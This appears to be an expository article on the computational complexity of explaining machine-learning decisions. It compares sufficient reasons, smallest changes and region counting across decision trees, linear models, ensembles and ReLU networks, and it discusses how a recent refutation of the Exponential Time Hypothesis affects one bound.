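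For a decision tree, a program can check a sufficient reason by removing every branch that contradicts the fixed values and testing whether the remaining leaves all give the same output. To find the smallest change to the input that alters the output, it works up from the leaves and calculates for each node the fewest changes needed to reach a leaf with a different output.

The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find. The path an input follows through the tree is always a sufficient reason, but it may be longer than necessary. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tree that recognizes Cattleya orchids. For a plant with all four features the tree tests, the path has four conditions, but fragrant flowers and sympodial growth (each new shoot takes over from the last) are enough. A program could shorten the path by dropping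 conditions one at a time as long as the rest are still sufficient. If it drops fragrance first, it is left with sympodial growth, large flowers and one or two leaves. It can't drop any of these, so it doesn't find the two-condition reason.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for one decision tree. Trees are more opaque than linear models on this question but less opaque on the counting question, so Barceló and colleagues do not rank the two overall. Networks are harder than trees on every question, and harder than linear models on every question except counting.

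#### Deeper networks

The questions are already this hard for networks with a few layers, so these classes do not separate shallow networks from deep ones. For the smallest-change question, Barceló and colleagues use a finer scale that treats the permitted number of changes as small compared with the network. Its levels correspond to the depth of circuits built from majority votes. For networks with 3t + 3 layers, the question is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. It is therefore at level 10 or below for networks with 6 layers (t = 1) and at level 11 or above for networks with 36 layers (t = 11).

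The deeper networks are therefore harder if each level of the scale is harder than the one before, which nobody has proved. The result also covers only networks whose weights have few digits, and it does not show that a 12-layer network is harder than a 6-layer one.

### Why a vote is harder than its voters

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ensembles and added a question about Shapley values, a common way to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. The last column of the table gives the number of linear models at which each question becomes as hard as it is for a large ensemble.

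| Question | Any number of trees | Fixed number of trees | Any number of linear models | Linear models enough for hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete | 2 |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | 5 |
| What is the smallest change? | NP-complete | P | NP-complete | 2 |
| How many inputs get an approval? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete | 1 |
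| What are the Shapley values? | #P-hard | P | #P-hard | 1 |

Checking a sufficient reason is quick for a single decision tree or linear model, but coNP-complete for an ensemble of either. Neural networks have no such gap between single models and ensembles, because an ensemble of networks is itself a network.

The vote causes the difficulty because it can encode a logic formula, as in Vidal and colleagues' proof about equivalent trees. Suppose a forest has five trees. Three of them each vote to refuse when one condition holds, and the conditions are "A and B", "not A" and "not B". The other two always vote to refuse. Refusal takes three votes, so the forest refuses an applicant whenever at least one condition holds. Every applicant meets at least one of these conditions, so the forest refuses everyone, and the empty set is a sufficient reason for every refusal.

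The same construction works for any number of conditions, and deciding whether they cover every possible applicant is coNP-complete. A program that could quickly check sufficient reasons for forests could also solve this problem quickly.

The problem stays hard even when each tree has only three tests, because such a tree can represent a condition on three inputs, and the logic problem remains coNP-complete when each condition involves only three inputs. Trees with a single test are an exception, because each vote depends on only one input, so a program can add up the votes for each input and find its worst value separately.

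#### Two linear models

The proof for two linear models uses the subset-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. For example, in the list 14, 23, 31 and 47, the numbers 31 and 47 add up to 78. Suppose each input determines whether one number is included in a total. One linear model votes "yes" if the total is at least 78, and the other votes "yes" if it is at most 78. If approval requires both votes, the pair approves only when the total is exactly 78. Deciding whether any change to the inputs can turn a refusal into an approval therefore means solving the subset-sum problem.

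This proof requires weights that are long numbers. If the weights are short whole numbers, a program can list every pair of totals the two models can reach, which makes the problem manageable.

#### A few trees

For a few trees, a program can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. It discards combinations whose leaves contradict each other or the fixed values, and checks the vote for the rest. With k trees of m leaves each, there are m^k combinations. Three trees of 1,000 leaves each have a billion combinations, which a computer can handle. If the same 3,000 leaves are divided among 375 trees of eight leaves each, there are more than 10^338. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who need explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This makes explanations easier to compute, but a reader may find three trees of 1,000 leaves no easier to follow.

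There is probably no method that keeps the number of trees out of the exponent. Two leaves are compatible if some applicant can reach both, and a possible combination is a set of k leaves that are all compatible with one another. Finding such a set is the clique problem, like finding k people in a crowd who all know each other. Researchers generally assume that no single power of the input's size is enough to bound the running time for every k.

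### Comparing whole models

Some hard questions concern the whole model. For example, Vidal and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to verify whether a single tree always gives the same output as a forest.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, study the same question for two networks. With one hidden layer, a program can answer it in polynomial time:

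1. Subtract one network from the other, which gives a larger network with one hidden layer.
2. Each neuron bends this network's output along one flat boundary. Group the neurons that share a boundary and check whether their bends cancel.
3. If any bend remains, the networks differ. If all of them cancel, the difference is a plain linear formula, and testing it at one more point than there are inputs shows whether it is always zero.

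With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete. The proof turns a logic formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and rises above zero near each solution otherwise. Comparing this network with one that always outputs zero therefore shows whether the formula has a solution. The network is fairly ordinary in size and structure. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, it has 800 neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second, and all its weights are 0, 1, 2, −1 or −2.

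The quick method for one hidden layer compares scores, but the auditor cares about decisions, and two networks with different scores can approve the same people. Stargalla and colleagues cite a proof by Froese and colleagues that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output. If the bank approves applicants with positive scores, it is hard even to tell whether such a network can approve anyone.

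Counting a network's linear regions, and therefore the rules in an exact conversion, is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. This holds for all six definitions of a region that Stargalla and colleagues found in the literature. These definitions can give different counts for the same network, ranging from three to seven regions in one small example. For three or more hidden layers, even a rough estimate can be hard. Under one definition, a formula with 20 variables can be converted into a network that has one region if the formula has no solution and at least 1,048,577 regions if it has any. A program that could quickly tell these two cases apart would quickly solve an NP-complete problem.

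### A running-time bound that lost its support

Stargalla and colleagues also proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no method can count the regions of every network with n inputs and two or more hidden layers in 2^o(n) time, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic proved that the hypothesis is false.

The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether a formula has a solution when each of its clauses contains three variables. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, it held that solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI's algorithm takes about

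2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, apart from a constant factor in the exponent and a polynomial factor outside it. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but only slightly. If the constant is one and the logarithms have base 2, the exponent for a million variables is still 97 percent of n.

The bound on region counting is therefore no longer supported, though this doesn't mean that anyone can count regions faster. The completeness results for trees, linear models, ensembles and networks are unaffected, because they depend on P ≠ NP and similar assumptions about the higher classes, which have not been refuted. The new algorithm also doesn't improve on the best method for subset-sum, the problem used to show the hardness of two linear models. That method takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

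A slightly weaker bound still holds if an older conjecture is true. The Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 states that no method solves every logic formula of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time, for any fixed ε above zero. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves a general rule for converting old bounds into new ones based on this hypothesis. Stargalla and colleagues' construction gives the network one input per variable, so under this rule counting regions in 2^(n^0.99) time is still impossible. The original bound also ruled out 2^(n / log n) time, which the new one does not.

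The results on the number of trees depend on the assumption about the clique problem. The refuted hypothesis implied that assumption, so its refutation removes one argument for it. But Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, treats it as a separate assumption that has not been refuted and derives other running-time bounds from it.

### Hard problems that solvers finish in a second

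A completeness result means that no fast method works on every model, if the usual assumptions hold, but one may still work on the bank's model. Audemard and colleagues tested this for decision trees in 2021. They trained the trees on 90 data sets without limiting their depth, and looked for smallest sufficient reasons with a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies every condition in one list and as many as possible in another. The solver had to keep enough of the input's values to contradict every path to a leaf with the opposite output, while dropping as many values as it could.

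| Data set | Average nodes per tree | Median length of smallest reason | Longest | Values in every sufficient reason (median) | Values in at least one (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 13,829 | 13 | 22 | 6 | 60 |
| Adult income | 12,934 | 16 | 36 | 7 | 263 |
| COMPAS | 1,230 | 6 | 14 | 3 | 16 |
| Farm advertisements | 545 | 20 | 99 | 16 | 73 |

Although finding even one smallest reason is NP-hard, the solver usually listed all of them quickly. The median time exceeded one second on only two of the 90 data sets, not counting a few cases with more than 10,000 smallest reasons. Dropping unnecessary conditions from the path often gave a smallest reason.

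Single trees are the easiest of the hard cases, so these times do not apply to a forest of 500 trees or a large network. Researchers use similar solvers for ensembles, and Vidal and colleagues' exact algorithm needed only seconds for forests of ten small trees. For the bank's model, the time a solver takes is better evidence of opacity than the complexity of the model's class. For example, a forest of 500 identical mortgage trees belongs to a hard class, but a program that removes the duplicates can explain any of the forest's decisions immediately.

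An estimate may also be enough for an auditor. Counting exactly how many inputs with certain fixed values lead to a refusal is #P-complete for networks, but anyone who can run the network can estimate the share from the same kind of random sample used to test a set of rules. However, if only one in a million such applicants is approved, the sample will almost certainly miss that approval, and even one approval means that the fixed values are not a sufficient reason for refusal.

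### Reasons that are quick to compute but of little use

A majority vote of 1,001 answers is a linear model, so a computer can find a smallest sufficient reason by sorting, but every such reason contains at least 501 answers. The two measures of opacity also give different results for a majority vote of 21 answers. Each decision is easy to explain, but stating the whole model takes 352,716 rules if each rule can only join single answers with "and".

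A decision can also have too many reasons. Audemard and colleagues found 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons for the classification of one image of a handwritten digit, some of which had few pixels in common, and more than 10^25 for one record in the Adult data. A bank that needs to give only one reason for a refusal could therefore pick one that leaves out the postal district, even if other reasons for the same refusal include it.

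For a single tree, an auditor can guard against this. Audemard and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that finds which values appear in every sufficient reason and which appear in at least one, without listing the reasons. If the district appears in no sufficient reason, it played no part in the refusal. If it appears in at least one, the auditor can ask the bank why its explanation left the district out.
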